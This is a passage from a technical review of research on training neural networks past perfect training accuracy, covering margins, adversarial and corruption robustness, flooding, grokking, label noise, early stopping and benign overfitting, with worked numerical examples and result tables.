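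However, the evidence covers only very small perturbations of photographs. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, each pixel could change by at most 0.0025. If pixels range from 0 to 1, that is about two thirds of a grey level, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The smallest limit Humayun and colleagues used was 0.03, twelve times as large, so AutoAttack has not confirmed their claim that a CIFAR-10 network became almost as accurate on attacked images as on unaltered ones.

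On MNIST, Fahradyan and colleagues did use a limit of 0.03. They trained that network with the squared loss, which is lowest at finite scores, so scores growing without bound probably don't explain the result there. In all their experiments, the gradient-based attacks took only ten steps per run, and a longer search might have found more misclassified inputs.

They also propose that massive activations cause region migration. Late in training, a few of the values passed between layers often grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed these massive activations in large language models, but Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image networks and simple fully connected networks.

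A massive activation can move a layer's input far from the points where its units switch on or off. Suppose a ReLU unit has weights (0.5, 1) and no bias. For the input (1, −0.5), the weighted sum is zero, so the input lies on the unit's switching boundary. If the first value grows to 100, the sum becomes 49.5. Dividing this by the length of the weight vector, 1.118, gives a distance to the boundary of about 44, so small changes to the input can't switch the unit off.

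Fahradyan and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large value has this effect on every unit in a ReLU network with residual connections. They assume that this value dominates the input to every layer and that every unit gives it enough weight. The proof doesn't cover attention or normalization layers. It guarantees low local complexity but not robustness, because it concerns the switching boundaries rather than the decision boundary.

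To test the explanation, they set the largest activations in trained networks to zero and, for comparison, did the same to randomly chosen ones. They then measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
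| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Language model trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M, a language model | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations raised local complexity and reduced consistency in all three networks, as the explanation predicts. But it also greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered data, so consistency may have fallen because the networks no longer worked properly. Removing random activations is a weak comparison, because most of them were already small.

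Earlier research on language models, which Fahradyan and colleagues cite, found that replacing massive activations with their average values hardly affects performance. A better test would keep those averages and vary their size. As it stands, the experiment shows that the trained networks depend on these activations, but not that the activations' growth during training made the networks robust.

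In Pythia language models, massive activations grew as robustness increased and local complexity fell. This is weak evidence about training past perfect accuracy, because Pythia 160M predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly only 41% of the time. The attack also changed the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, and someone who can only type text can't change those vectors arbitrarily.

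### Robustness to noise and blur

Longer training may have the opposite effect on robustness to natural corruptions such as noise, blur and changes in contrast. These corruptions aren't designed to fool the network, so a network that resists them can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a ResNet-18's internal signals for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. In the early layers, the signals were most similar near the beginning of training and became less similar as training continued. In the deeper layers, the similarity fluctuated without a clear decline.

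To preserve a ResNet-50's early layers, Yang and colleagues froze them partway through training and continued to train the rest. This raised the network's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy rose to 43.1% when they instead restored the early layers to an earlier state and then trained them slowly. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, both methods lowered a smaller network's accuracy on clean images from 84.6% to 84.2%.

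These experiments don't isolate the phase after perfect training accuracy. The similarity begins to fall early in training, and the ImageNet runs lasted only 90 epochs. Yang and colleagues also measured the decline within individual layers, which doesn't show that the whole network becomes less accurate on corrupted images as training continues. Later layers may compensate for part of the decline.

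Su and colleagues also found the early layers more stable, in their case under adversarial attack. They built a simple classifier that uses the early layers of an ordinary network and gives each image the label of the nearest class mean. It correctly labelled about 40% of the adversarial images that fooled the full network. But the attack targeted the full network, so one aimed at the simple classifier would probably reduce its accuracy further.

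## Why test loss, test accuracy and the margin can move in different directions

The argument that longer training makes a network more robust assumes that the network keeps its accuracy on new data while its margin grows. Most of the networks described so far did, but a few lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and one became slightly less accurate on MNIST. Whether such a network seems to overfit depends partly on which measure one uses, because test loss can rise while test accuracy improves, and margins on the training set can grow while test accuracy falls.

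### Rising test loss without new errors

Suppose a classifier with two labels is tested on ten points. Nine have an output margin of 1 and one has an output margin of −0.5, so the classifier gets only that one wrong. The table shows what happens when the weights grow without changing direction. Confidence is the probability that the network gives to the label it predicts.

| Factor applied to all scores | Mean test loss | Test error | Average confidence |
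|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 10% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 10% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 5.00 | 10% | 100% |

The loss falls at first because the network's accuracy is higher than its confidence. It then rises because the loss on the nine correct points is already close to zero, while the loss on the misclassified point grows in proportion to its score.

Soudry and colleagues proved that long training has this effect on linear classifiers. After t steps the weights are roughly ŵ log t, so if the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least one held-out example, the held-out loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log t. In the earlier example with ŵ = (1/3, 2/3), the test point (1, −1) with label +1 has a score of −1/3 under ŵ. Training for a thousand times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the loss on this point and divides the training loss by a thousand.

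Their convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved in much the same way.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Most of the improvement in validation error came before the network fitted every training image. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, validation loss rose by 17% and validation error barely changed, so the run is weak evidence that validation accuracy keeps improving once training accuracy is perfect. Soudry and colleagues also give 8.3% as the final error of the same run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

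The test loss rises because the network grows more confident in its mistakes. If the correctly classified images contribute almost nothing to the loss at epoch 4,000, the average loss on a misclassified image is 1.18/0.089, or about 13, so the network typically gives the true label a probability of about two in a million. At epoch 100, the same calculation gives an average loss of at most 5.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5%.

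The rising test loss matters to anyone who uses the network's probabilities. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. A hospital that sends only uncertain scans to a doctor needs good calibration, because if the network is almost certain about every scan, the doctor will see none of them. Soudry and colleagues write that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, only that its weights are getting larger. They are right about the labels it predicts, but its probabilities do get worse.

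Dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data can undo much of the increase in test loss. In the ten-point example, dividing the largest scores by about 33 brings the loss back from 5.00 to 0.21 without changing any predicted label. Rescaling can't fix a decision boundary that has moved to a worse place, so a loss that stays high after rescaling is better evidence of overfitting than a high raw loss.

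Soudry and colleagues recommend using the validation error, rather than the validation or training loss, to decide when to stop training. But the error is noisy because it is measured on a limited number of images. With 10,000 held-out images, an error of 9% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, as large as many of the late changes that researchers report.

### Why researchers expected larger margins to improve accuracy

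The idea that large margins protect against overfitting is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote, often didn't overfit even when training continued after training error reached zero. In 1998, Robert Schapire and others proposed that this happened because the extra rounds kept enlarging the margins. Peter Bartlett and others extended this reasoning to deep networks in 2017 by dividing the output margins by a measure of how much the network can magnify its inputs.

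Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, give a simple version of the resulting bound. They divide each example's output margin by an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, and they consider the margins of all training examples instead of only the smallest. For a threshold γ chosen in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n training examples:

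test error ≤ (share of training examples with a margin below γ) + C/γ + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The constant C measures the flexibility of the whole class of networks. It is proportional to the number of labels and to how well networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can match random signs on the training inputs.

Suppose C is 0.5, n is 50,000, δ is 1%, and 3% of the training examples have margins below 10. The bound on the test error is then 3% + 5% + 0.7%, or 8.7%. If training doubles every margin, the same 3% of examples have margins below 20, and the bound with γ = 20 is 3% + 2.5% + 0.7%, or 6.2%.

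The bound is only an upper limit on the test error, so the error can rise while the bound falls. C can also be so large that the bound exceeds 100% and rules out no error rate. In 1999, Leo Breiman designed a voting algorithm that produced larger margins than AdaBoost throughout the training set but made more errors on new data. He concluded that trying too hard to enlarge the margins leads to overfitting.

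### Breiman's dilemma in neural networks

Zhu and colleagues found the same conflict in image networks. They randomly permuted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained networks with five convolutional layers on this data. They then compared networks with different numbers of channels (the separate filter outputs in each layer).

When the network had 50 channels and about 93,000 parameters, the test error began to rise after about ten epochs, while the training error kept falling to zero. The small margins on the training set grew throughout training, but the large ones grew only until about epoch 10 and then shrank. Fitting the remaining difficult images apparently required reducing the largest margins. Someone watching only the training margins could have stopped training at about the point where the test error began to rise.

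In the network with 400 channels and 5.8 million parameters, test error rose in a similar way, but the large margins kept growing along with the small ones. The network had enough capacity to increase all the margins at once, so the overfitting was not visible in the margin distribution.

Whether this warning appears depends on the dataset as well as the number of parameters. The large margins of the 400-channel network did turn downwards on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. The margins of a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters improved steadily on CIFAR-100 but turned downwards on Mini-ImageNet, a harder dataset.

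The warning also depends on how one estimates the Lipschitz constant. Zhu and colleagues mostly used a quick estimate that gave values between about 10^17 and 10^21. A more accurate method gave values of around 1,000 and revealed the turn in somewhat larger networks, but it also failed once the networks were large enough. The failure at 400 channels was not complete, because in one run the 95th percentile of the training margins still identified both low points of the test error.

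These experiments show that growing margins don't guarantee stable test accuracy. They are weaker evidence about training past perfect accuracy, because the overfitting began around epoch 10, when the networks were still making training errors. The training data also contained wrong labels, which were harmful to fit.

### Setting the normalized margin directly

In an ordinary training run, the margin changes along with the weights, the loss and the training time, so a correlation between margin and accuracy doesn't show that the margin affects accuracy. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) therefore fixed the margin in advance. They scaled all inputs to the same length and rescaled the weights of every layer to a fixed length after each step. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with a squared loss that is zero only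 when every training example has a chosen output margin α. Because the lengths were fixed, choosing α also set the normalized margin.

The researchers first trained two networks on 1,000 MNIST images, one with the true labels and one with random labels. When the weights were unconstrained, the network with true labels had larger normalized margins, as the theory of Bartlett and others predicts. The researchers then fixed the norm of each layer's weights and set a target margin 100 times as large for the random labels. This gave the network with random labels the larger normalized margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing, compared with 81% for the other network.

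In another experiment, two networks trained on the same 500 correctly labelled images with the same target margin, but one was also trained to fit 1,000 randomly labelled images. Their normalized margins on the correctly labelled images were almost identical, yet test accuracy was 81% without the random labels and 35% with them. Even without wrong labels, networks with matching margins can generalize differently. Farhang and colleagues drew random weights until a network correctly classified five images of zeros and ones, then trained a second network to produce the same outputs on those images. Over 1,000 such pairs, the average test accuracy of the random networks differed from that of the trained networks at some widths.

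They got the opposite result in a more ordinary setting, where two-layer networks trained on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images became more accurate as their normalized margin increased. This happened whether they changed the initial size of the weights, the target margin or the normalized margin itself. The three curves of accuracy against normalized margin nearly coincided.

Farhang and colleagues explain this with a model in which the training data only partly determine the network's score on a new input. The part the data determine is the signal, which grows in proportion to the target margin γ. The rest is noise, whose size depends on the scale σ of the weights in each of the L layers. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to γ/σ^L, which serves as the normalized margin.

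Under this model, averaging the scores of m independently trained networks divides the noise by √m, so 100 networks with a margin of 1 should be about as accurate as one network with a margin of 10. In experiments on classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, averages of many small-margin networks did reach the accuracy of single large-margin networks.

A larger normalized margin can improve accuracy, but other differences between networks can easily outweigh this effect. The evidence comes from small subsets of MNIST and from separately trained networks. It doesn't show how much accuracy one network gains as its margin grows late in training.

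### Flooding

Ishida and colleagues' flooding method keeps the training loss J near a small flood level b by minimizing |J − b| + b instead of J. In practice, the method computes this separately for each random batch.

If every example has the same margin, a training loss of 0.05 corresponds to an output margin of about 3 and 95% confidence in the right label. Holding the loss near that level, as flooding does, therefore keeps the typical output margin from growing indefinitely. The normalized margin can still increase if the weights change direction or shrink.

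Ishida and colleagues trained networks for 500 epochs and chose the value of b, out of eleven between 0 and 0.10, that gave the highest accuracy on held-out data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "None" means b = 0 (no flooding) did best on the held-out data.

| Dataset and network | Last epoch | Last epoch, flooding | Early stopping | Early stopping, flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.45 | 98.76 | 98.48 | 98.66 |
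| with weight decay | 98.53 | 98.58 | 98.51 | 98.64 |
| with batch normalization | 98.60 | 98.72 | 98.66 | 98.65 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters), fully connected | 92.27 | 93.15 | 92.24 | 92.90 |
| with weight decay | 92.21 | 92.53 | 92.24 | 93.15 |
| with batch normalization | 92.98 | 93.80 | 92.81 | 93.74 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 92.38 | 92.78 | 92.41 | 92.79 |
| with weight decay | 93.20 | none | 92.99 | 93.42 |
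| CIFAR-10, ResNet44 | 75.38 | 75.31 | 74.98 | 75.52 |
| with augmentation and smaller late steps | 88.05 | 89.61 | 88.06 | 89.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet44 | 46.00 | 45.83 | 46.87 | 46.73 |
| with augmentation and smaller late steps | 63.38 | 63.70 | 63.24 | none |

At the last epoch, flooding raised accuracy in nine of the twelve settings and lowered it slightly in two. The largest gain was 1.56 points, on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation. Most of the MNIST gains are too small to trust, because the standard error at this accuracy is about 0.12 points.

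Without flooding, early stopping improved accuracy in six settings and reduced it in six, mostly by a few hundredths or tenths of a point. Training these networks for all 500 epochs therefore did little or no harm compared with keeping the checkpoint that did best on held-out data. Flooding seems to have led the networks to better weights than ordinary training reached at any point, rather than merely preventing a late decline.

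At the flood level that did best on held-out data, the networks often still classified every training image correctly. Flooding helped more on small artificial datasets with some flipped labels. On one with 10% of labels flipped, flooding raised test accuracy at the last epoch from 78.5% to 85.8%, while early stopping alone reached 83.9%.

Ishida and colleagues suggest that the weights wander at a constant loss until they reach a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the loss is just above b, so the first step goes downhill, and the next goes uphill from the new position. If both steps have size η and the gradient is g, the two almost cancel, and the weights change by about

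−(η²/2) × (gradient of |g|²).

This small remaining movement shrinks the gradient, which tends to lead towards flatter regions. In the experiments, the test loss became flatter during flooding.

*Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* also proves that flooding can make the training loss a better estimate of the loss on new data. Suppose the loss on new data is 0.3, the training loss is 0.02 and the flood level b is 0.1. The flooded loss is 0.18, as far above b as the training loss is below it, which is closer to 0.3. But the proof applies to a network fixed in advance, so it doesn't show that training on the flooded loss produces a more accurate network.

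Researchers have since extended the method. AdaFlood (2024) adapts the flood level, and *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) applies flooding class by class to datasets where some classes have far fewer images than others.

### Grokking and its reverse

Grokking is the clearest case in which stopping at perfect training accuracy would be a mistake. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer ReLU network to add numbers modulo 97 on 40% of all possible pairs. The network fitted all of these within a million steps, but its accuracy on new pairs was still close to chance. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

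Lyu and colleagues attribute the delay to a change in which margin training maximizes. Their theory covers homogeneous networks of order L that start with large weights and train with a small weight decay λ. Early in training, the direction of the weights barely changes, and weight decay shrinks them to roughly αe^(−λt) times a fixed starting vector, where α is the scale of the initial weights. The output is proportional to the L-th power of αe^(−λt). If α is 100 and L is 2, this factor starts at 10,000, so a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the training set.

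While the direction of the weights barely changes, the network behaves like a linear classifier on fixed features, which are the gradients of the initial network's output with respect to its weights. Training finds the largest margin for these features, but the features may have little to do with the task.

This ends when αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, at time (log α)/λ. A tiny change in direction is then no longer enough to fit the data, so the weights have to turn further. Lyu and colleagues prove that shortly afterwards the network comes close to a KKT point of the problem of maximizing its normalized margin. The switch is quick compared with the wait before it. The formula also explains why larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump in their experiments. Without weight decay, the network still generalized perfectly in the end, but it improved gradually.

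A change in which margin training maximises can also destroy accuracy. Lyu and colleagues studied a linear classifier with weights w_k = u_k² − v_k², where u_k and v_k are the trained parameters. Early in training, the classifier approaches the largest margin for weights of a fixed Euclidean length. Later, it tends towards the largest margin for a fixed sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours relying on a few coordinates.

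If the training set is a single point at (3, 4) with the label +1, the early classifier points in the direction (3, 4) and uses both coordinates. The late one points in the direction (0, 1) and uses only the second coordinate, which is the larger one in the training point. On a new point at (−2, 1), the early classifier predicts −1 and the late one predicts +1. At (2, −1), both predictions are reversed. The late classifier is right on both new points if the true label is the sign of the second coordinate, while the early one is right on both if the label is the sign of 3x₁ + 4x₂.

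Lyu and colleagues trained classifiers under two labeling rules. When only 3 of 100,000 coordinates determined the label, test accuracy was poor at first and then rose to 100%. When the label depended on a direction that used all the coordinates and separated the classes by a wide gap, the classifier first reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much longer training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, about the same as guessing. They call this decline misgrokking.

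During misgrokking, further training can also make the training points harder to attack in one sense while ruining predictions on new data. For a linear classifier, the late margin is the distance to the boundary when an attacker may change every coordinate by up to the same amount. In the small example, this distance rises from 25/7 (about 3.6) to 4, while the Euclidean distance falls from 5 to 4.

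These results show what can happen rather than what usually happens. The theorem requires smooth activations, very large initial weights and very small weight decay, and it doesn't guarantee that the late phase reaches the largest margin. The experiment with modular addition used a ReLU network, which the proof doesn't cover.

Flatness offers a different explanation for delayed generalization. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with an added loss term that depended on flatness. The researchers removed this term at epoch 200, and the network generalized late. The two explanations may be compatible, since Lyu and colleagues also suggest that a late move towards flatter regions could cause grokking, though perhaps with a less sudden transition.

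### Reinforcement learning from one example

Language models can also improve on new problems after they have learned to solve their training problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single word problem about wind pressure on a sail. At each step, the model generated 1,024 solutions and received a reward for each one with the correct final answer.

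Training accuracy levelled off near 100% before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. Over the whole run, the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

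The model eventually overfit its training problem, after about 1,400 steps with the first problem and 1,800 with the other. Its solutions to that problem became long mixtures of correct calculations and meaningless text in several languages, but its solutions to test problems remained readable, and it still scored 74% on MATH500 at step 1,860.

An image classifier can keep learning after it reaches perfect accuracy because the cross-entropy loss always leaves a small gradient. Here, each solution instead receives a reward of 0 or 1, and the algorithm compares eight solutions at a time and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight are correct, the rewards provide no training signal. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups still contain a mistake, so the model can keep learning from roughly ten of the 128 groups in each step.

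This probably explains why variety in the solutions mattered. Without a term that rewards variety, the model improved little after step 150. Adding the term raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly added another 0.8. Weight decay made almost no difference, which suggests that the late improvement isn't the kind of grokking that Lyu and colleagues describe.

Much of the gain may reflect abilities that the model already had. Training with only the term that encourages varied outputs, and no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score to 63.4% within 20 steps. Wang and colleagues also found that some training problems helped mainly by correcting the answers' format. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose MATH500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem. The reported scores are also somewhat too favourable because the researchers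 selected the checkpoints with the best test results.

More training data didn't prevent a late decline. With the 1,209 problems, test performance began to drop before training accuracy had levelled off or the fit was perfect. In the same experiment, the model trained far past a perfect fit kept improving.

### Repeated fine-tuning on worked solutions

Fine-tuning on worked solutions is closer to ordinary classifier training, because the model learns to predict each token of a long written solution using the cross-entropy loss. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and Blankevoort (2026) trained Olmo3-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, either for 128 epochs on 400 solutions or for one epoch on 51,200, so it saw the same number of examples either way. The model trained for 128 epochs scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher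 on difficult mathematics and science tests and forgot no more of its earlier abilities.

The benefit of more epochs levelled off once the model had fully memorized the training solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore propose using the share of training tokens the model predicts correctly to decide when to stop. Their results support training up to a perfect fit but don't show further gains beyond it.

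*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a similar benefit from repetition in Qwen3-14B-Base. With 640 training steps and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 solutions worked better than one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, with batches eight times as large, worked better still. Repetition was therefore the better use of a fixed amount of training, but more varied data still helped.

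## How noisy labels and scarce data make long training harmful

Long training is most likely to reduce accuracy when some training labels are wrong. Once a classifier has fitted a wrong label, the mislabelled example is often the one nearest the decision boundary, so a growing normalized margin mostly means the boundary is moving away from that example. Long training can also do harm when every label is correct but examples are few relative to the number of features.

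### One wrong label among ten

Suppose the correct label of every input is the sign of its first coordinate. The training set has nine copies of the point (3, 0), correctly labelled +1, and one point at (−1, 4), wrongly labelled +1. A linear classifier without a bias term can fit all ten labels. The table shows gradient descent from zero weights, with a step size of 0.01 on the total logistic loss. New inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the test error is the angle between the learned boundary and the true one, divided by 180 degrees.

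| Steps | Angle to the true boundary | Test error | Distance from the boundary to the correct points | Distance to the mislabelled point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9° | 5% | 2.97 | not yet fitted |
| 7 | 15° | 8% | 2.90 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 39° | 22% | 2.34 | 1.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 42° | 23% | 2.22 | 1.94 |
| Limit | 45° | 25% | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The nine correct points mostly determine the first step, so the boundary starts out close to the true one. The classifier reaches perfect training accuracy at step 7, with the mislabelled point barely on the side of its given label. Most of the damage comes after this. The smallest distance from any training point to the boundary grows from 0.05 to 2.12, as margin maximization predicts, but the test error triples and the correct points become easier to attack.

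The correct points outnumber the mislabelled one, but that doesn't stop it from shifting the final boundary. Late in training, the mislabelled point has 5.4 times the weight of each correct point in the gradient. With 9,000 copies of (3, 0) instead of nine, the boundary would turn more slowly but end in the same place, because the max-margin solution depends only on the positions of the nearest points, not their number.

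If the training set also had correctly labelled points all around (−1, 4), no linear classifier could fit every label, but a large network could by bending its boundary around the mislabelled point. The damage might then be limited to nearby inputs.

The same process helps when the example nearest the boundary is unusual but correctly labelled. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) shows pairs of unusual, closely similar images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, one from the training set and one from the test set. An ordinary network classified both correctly, while an adversarially trained network that failed to fit the training image also got the test image wrong. Training cannot directly distinguish a rare example from a mislabelled one, so whether fitting the last few examples helps depends on how many are labelled correctly.

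### Early stopping in logistic regression

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that stopping early can be much better than training to the limit when labels are noisy. They assume that the inputs x follow a normal distribution and that a true weight vector w* determines the probability of each label:

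probability of +1 = 1/(1 + exp(−x·w*)).

An input with a true score of 2, for example, has an 88% probability of being labeled +1, so even the best classifier is wrong on about 12% of such inputs. There are at least as many features as training examples (n), so a linear classifier can fit every training label, including the unlikely ones. Gradient descent starts from zero and uses a small fixed step size.

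Their results concern the excess logistic risk, which is the expected loss on new data minus the loss of the true weights. They stop training as soon as the training loss falls to that of a reference vector v, which keeps only the k most important directions of w*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is then at most a constant times

√(max{1, T‖v‖²} × ln²(n/δ) / n) + (variance of the part of the true score that v leaves out),

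where T is the average squared length of an input. If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms approach zero, so with enough data the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones. This holds for every problem that satisfies the assumptions.

The proof relies on a limit on how far the weights can travel. For any vector u, the weights w after t steps of size η satisfy

‖w − u‖²/(2ηt) + training loss of w ≤ training loss of u + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

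As long as the training loss of w is still at least that of u, w is within ‖u‖ of u, so its norm is at most 2‖u‖. Stopping when the two losses are equal therefore gives a low training loss with fairly small weights, which limits how much noise the classifier can fit.

Nobody knows w* in practice, so the theorem's ideal stopping time can't be used directly. Someone training a real classifier would have to estimate it from held-out data.

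Without early stopping, the excess logistic risk grows to infinity as the norm of the weights increases, and the classifier's probabilities stay a fixed amount away from the true ones. Neither result shows that the predicted labels become less accurate.

A separate theorem covers the predicted labels of classifiers that interpolate, meaning they fit every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. Wu and colleagues assume that only a limited number of directions affect the label and that there are roughly n ln n features. Under these assumptions, the test error of every interpolating classifier exceeds the lowest possible error by at least a constant divided by √(ln n × ln(1/δ)).

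This bound shrinks so slowly that an interpolating classifier needs exponentially many examples. If the constant and ln(1/δ) were both 1, getting within 10 percentage points of the best possible error would take at least e^100, or about 10^43, examples. With early-stopped gradient descent, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks.

The bound applies to every classifier that fits all the labels, including the first one that gradient descent reaches. It therefore measures the harm from reaching perfect training accuracy on noisy labels, not from training further. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the max-margin classifier does even worse, with an excess error that never approaches zero. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, excess loss and excess error were small at a well-chosen stopping time and grew once the classifier fit every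 training label.

Early stopping has an effect similar to L2 regularization, which is equivalent to weight decay under plain gradient descent. Wu and colleagues compared the weights after t steps with the weights that minimize the penalized loss, using a penalty strength of λ = 1/(ηt), where η is the step size. The angle between the two weight vectors is never more than 45 degrees, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. With a step size of 0.1, stopping after 1,000 steps roughly corresponds to λ = 0.01, and stopping after 10,000 steps to λ = 0.001.

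The benefit of stopping early depends on the noise. Earlier researchers derived similar guarantees for data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but Wu and colleagues note that those results don't imply any such benefit.

### Larger margins from more features

A large margin on the training set may be weak evidence that a classifier has learned the right rule. When there are far more features than examples, a classifier can separate even randomly labeled examples by a large margin.

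Suppose n examples have p independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and p is much larger than n. Each example has a length of about √p and is nearly perpendicular to the others. If the classifier's weight vector is the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its label, its length is about √(np). Every example's distance from the boundary, or margin, is then about p/√(np) = √(p/n). This calculation doesn't assume the labels are correct, so with 100 times as many features as examples, the margin is about 10 even if the labels are random.

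In *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) calculated the largest margin and the resulting test error for large numbers of features and training examples. Adding features can't shrink the largest margin, because the classifier can give the new features zero weight. But the test error may rise or fall, depending on what the new features contain.

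| Features | Test error of the max-margin classifier as features are added |
|---|---|
| Independent features, with a true rule that depends on one direction among all of them | Rises towards 50% |
| Independent features, with a true rule that uses 800 of them (400 training examples) | Falls until the classifier has all 800, then rises |
| Random nonlinear functions of a fixed set of inputs, as in a two-layer network with an untrained first layer | Falls throughout |

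The table starts where there are just enough features to separate the training data. When features are independent, each added feature makes the right direction harder to find. When the true rule uses 800 features, each added feature from that set also provides missing information, which helps more than the added difficulty hurts. The result for random nonlinear functions depends on the conjecture, supported by simulations, that a simpler model behaves the same way.

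Montanari and colleagues also checked a standard margin-based upper bound on test error. In both settings with independent features, the bound was always above 100%, so it ruled out no error rate. They compared classifiers with different numbers of features, all trained to the limit, so their results don't show how test error changes from one epoch to the next.

### When fitting wrong labels costs almost nothing

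A model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict new data almost as well as possible. This is called benign overfitting. It can happen if the data have many weak features that carry no information about the label but let the model tell individual training examples apart.

Suppose the first coordinate of each input is its correct label, +1 or −1. Each input also has 10,000 weak coordinates, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. The training set has 100 examples, ten of them mislabelled. Each example's weak coordinates form a vector of length about 10, nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other examples. The weak coordinates therefore identify the example.

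The shortest weight vector that gives every training example an output margin of 1 has a weight of about 0.4 on the first coordinate. This coordinate adds about 0.4 to the margin of a correctly labelled example, so the fingerprint has to contribute the other 0.6 or so. It subtracts about 0.4 from the margin of a mislabelled example, so the fingerprint has to contribute about 1.4.

A new example's fingerprint matches none of the 100 in the training set, so its weak coordinates add only a random amount to the score, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The first coordinate adds 0.4 in the right direction, more than five times that standard deviation, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake on new data. With only 1,000 weak coordinates and fingerprints of the same length, the standard deviation is about 0.24 and the test error is about 4%.

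In the two-dimensional example, the classifier had no spare directions, so it could fit the wrong label only by turning the boundary it also used for new data. Here the classifier fits the wrong labels with coordinates that hardly affect its predictions on new examples.

*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2021) describes the general condition as a balance between a few important directions that carry the signal and many unimportant ones that absorb the noise. Classification tolerates larger errors than regression, where the model has to predict a number. In the example, the first coordinate gives a new input a score of only 0.4 instead of 1, which is a poor estimate of the number but has the right sign. The paper proves that the same solution can succeed at both tasks, only at classification, or at neither.

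They also proved that with enough features, every training example ends up equally close to the boundary. The max-margin classifier is then the shortest weight vector that fits the labels exactly as numbers, so gradient descent leads to the same predictions with cross-entropy or squared loss. In that case, late training no longer concentrates on a few mislabelled points, although in the example their fingerprints still get more than twice the weight of those of the correctly labelled points.

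These results are compatible with the theorems of Wu and colleagues. Benign overfitting requires a suitable combination of strong and weak features, while their guarantee for early stopping holds for every problem in their model.

### Accuracy without robustness

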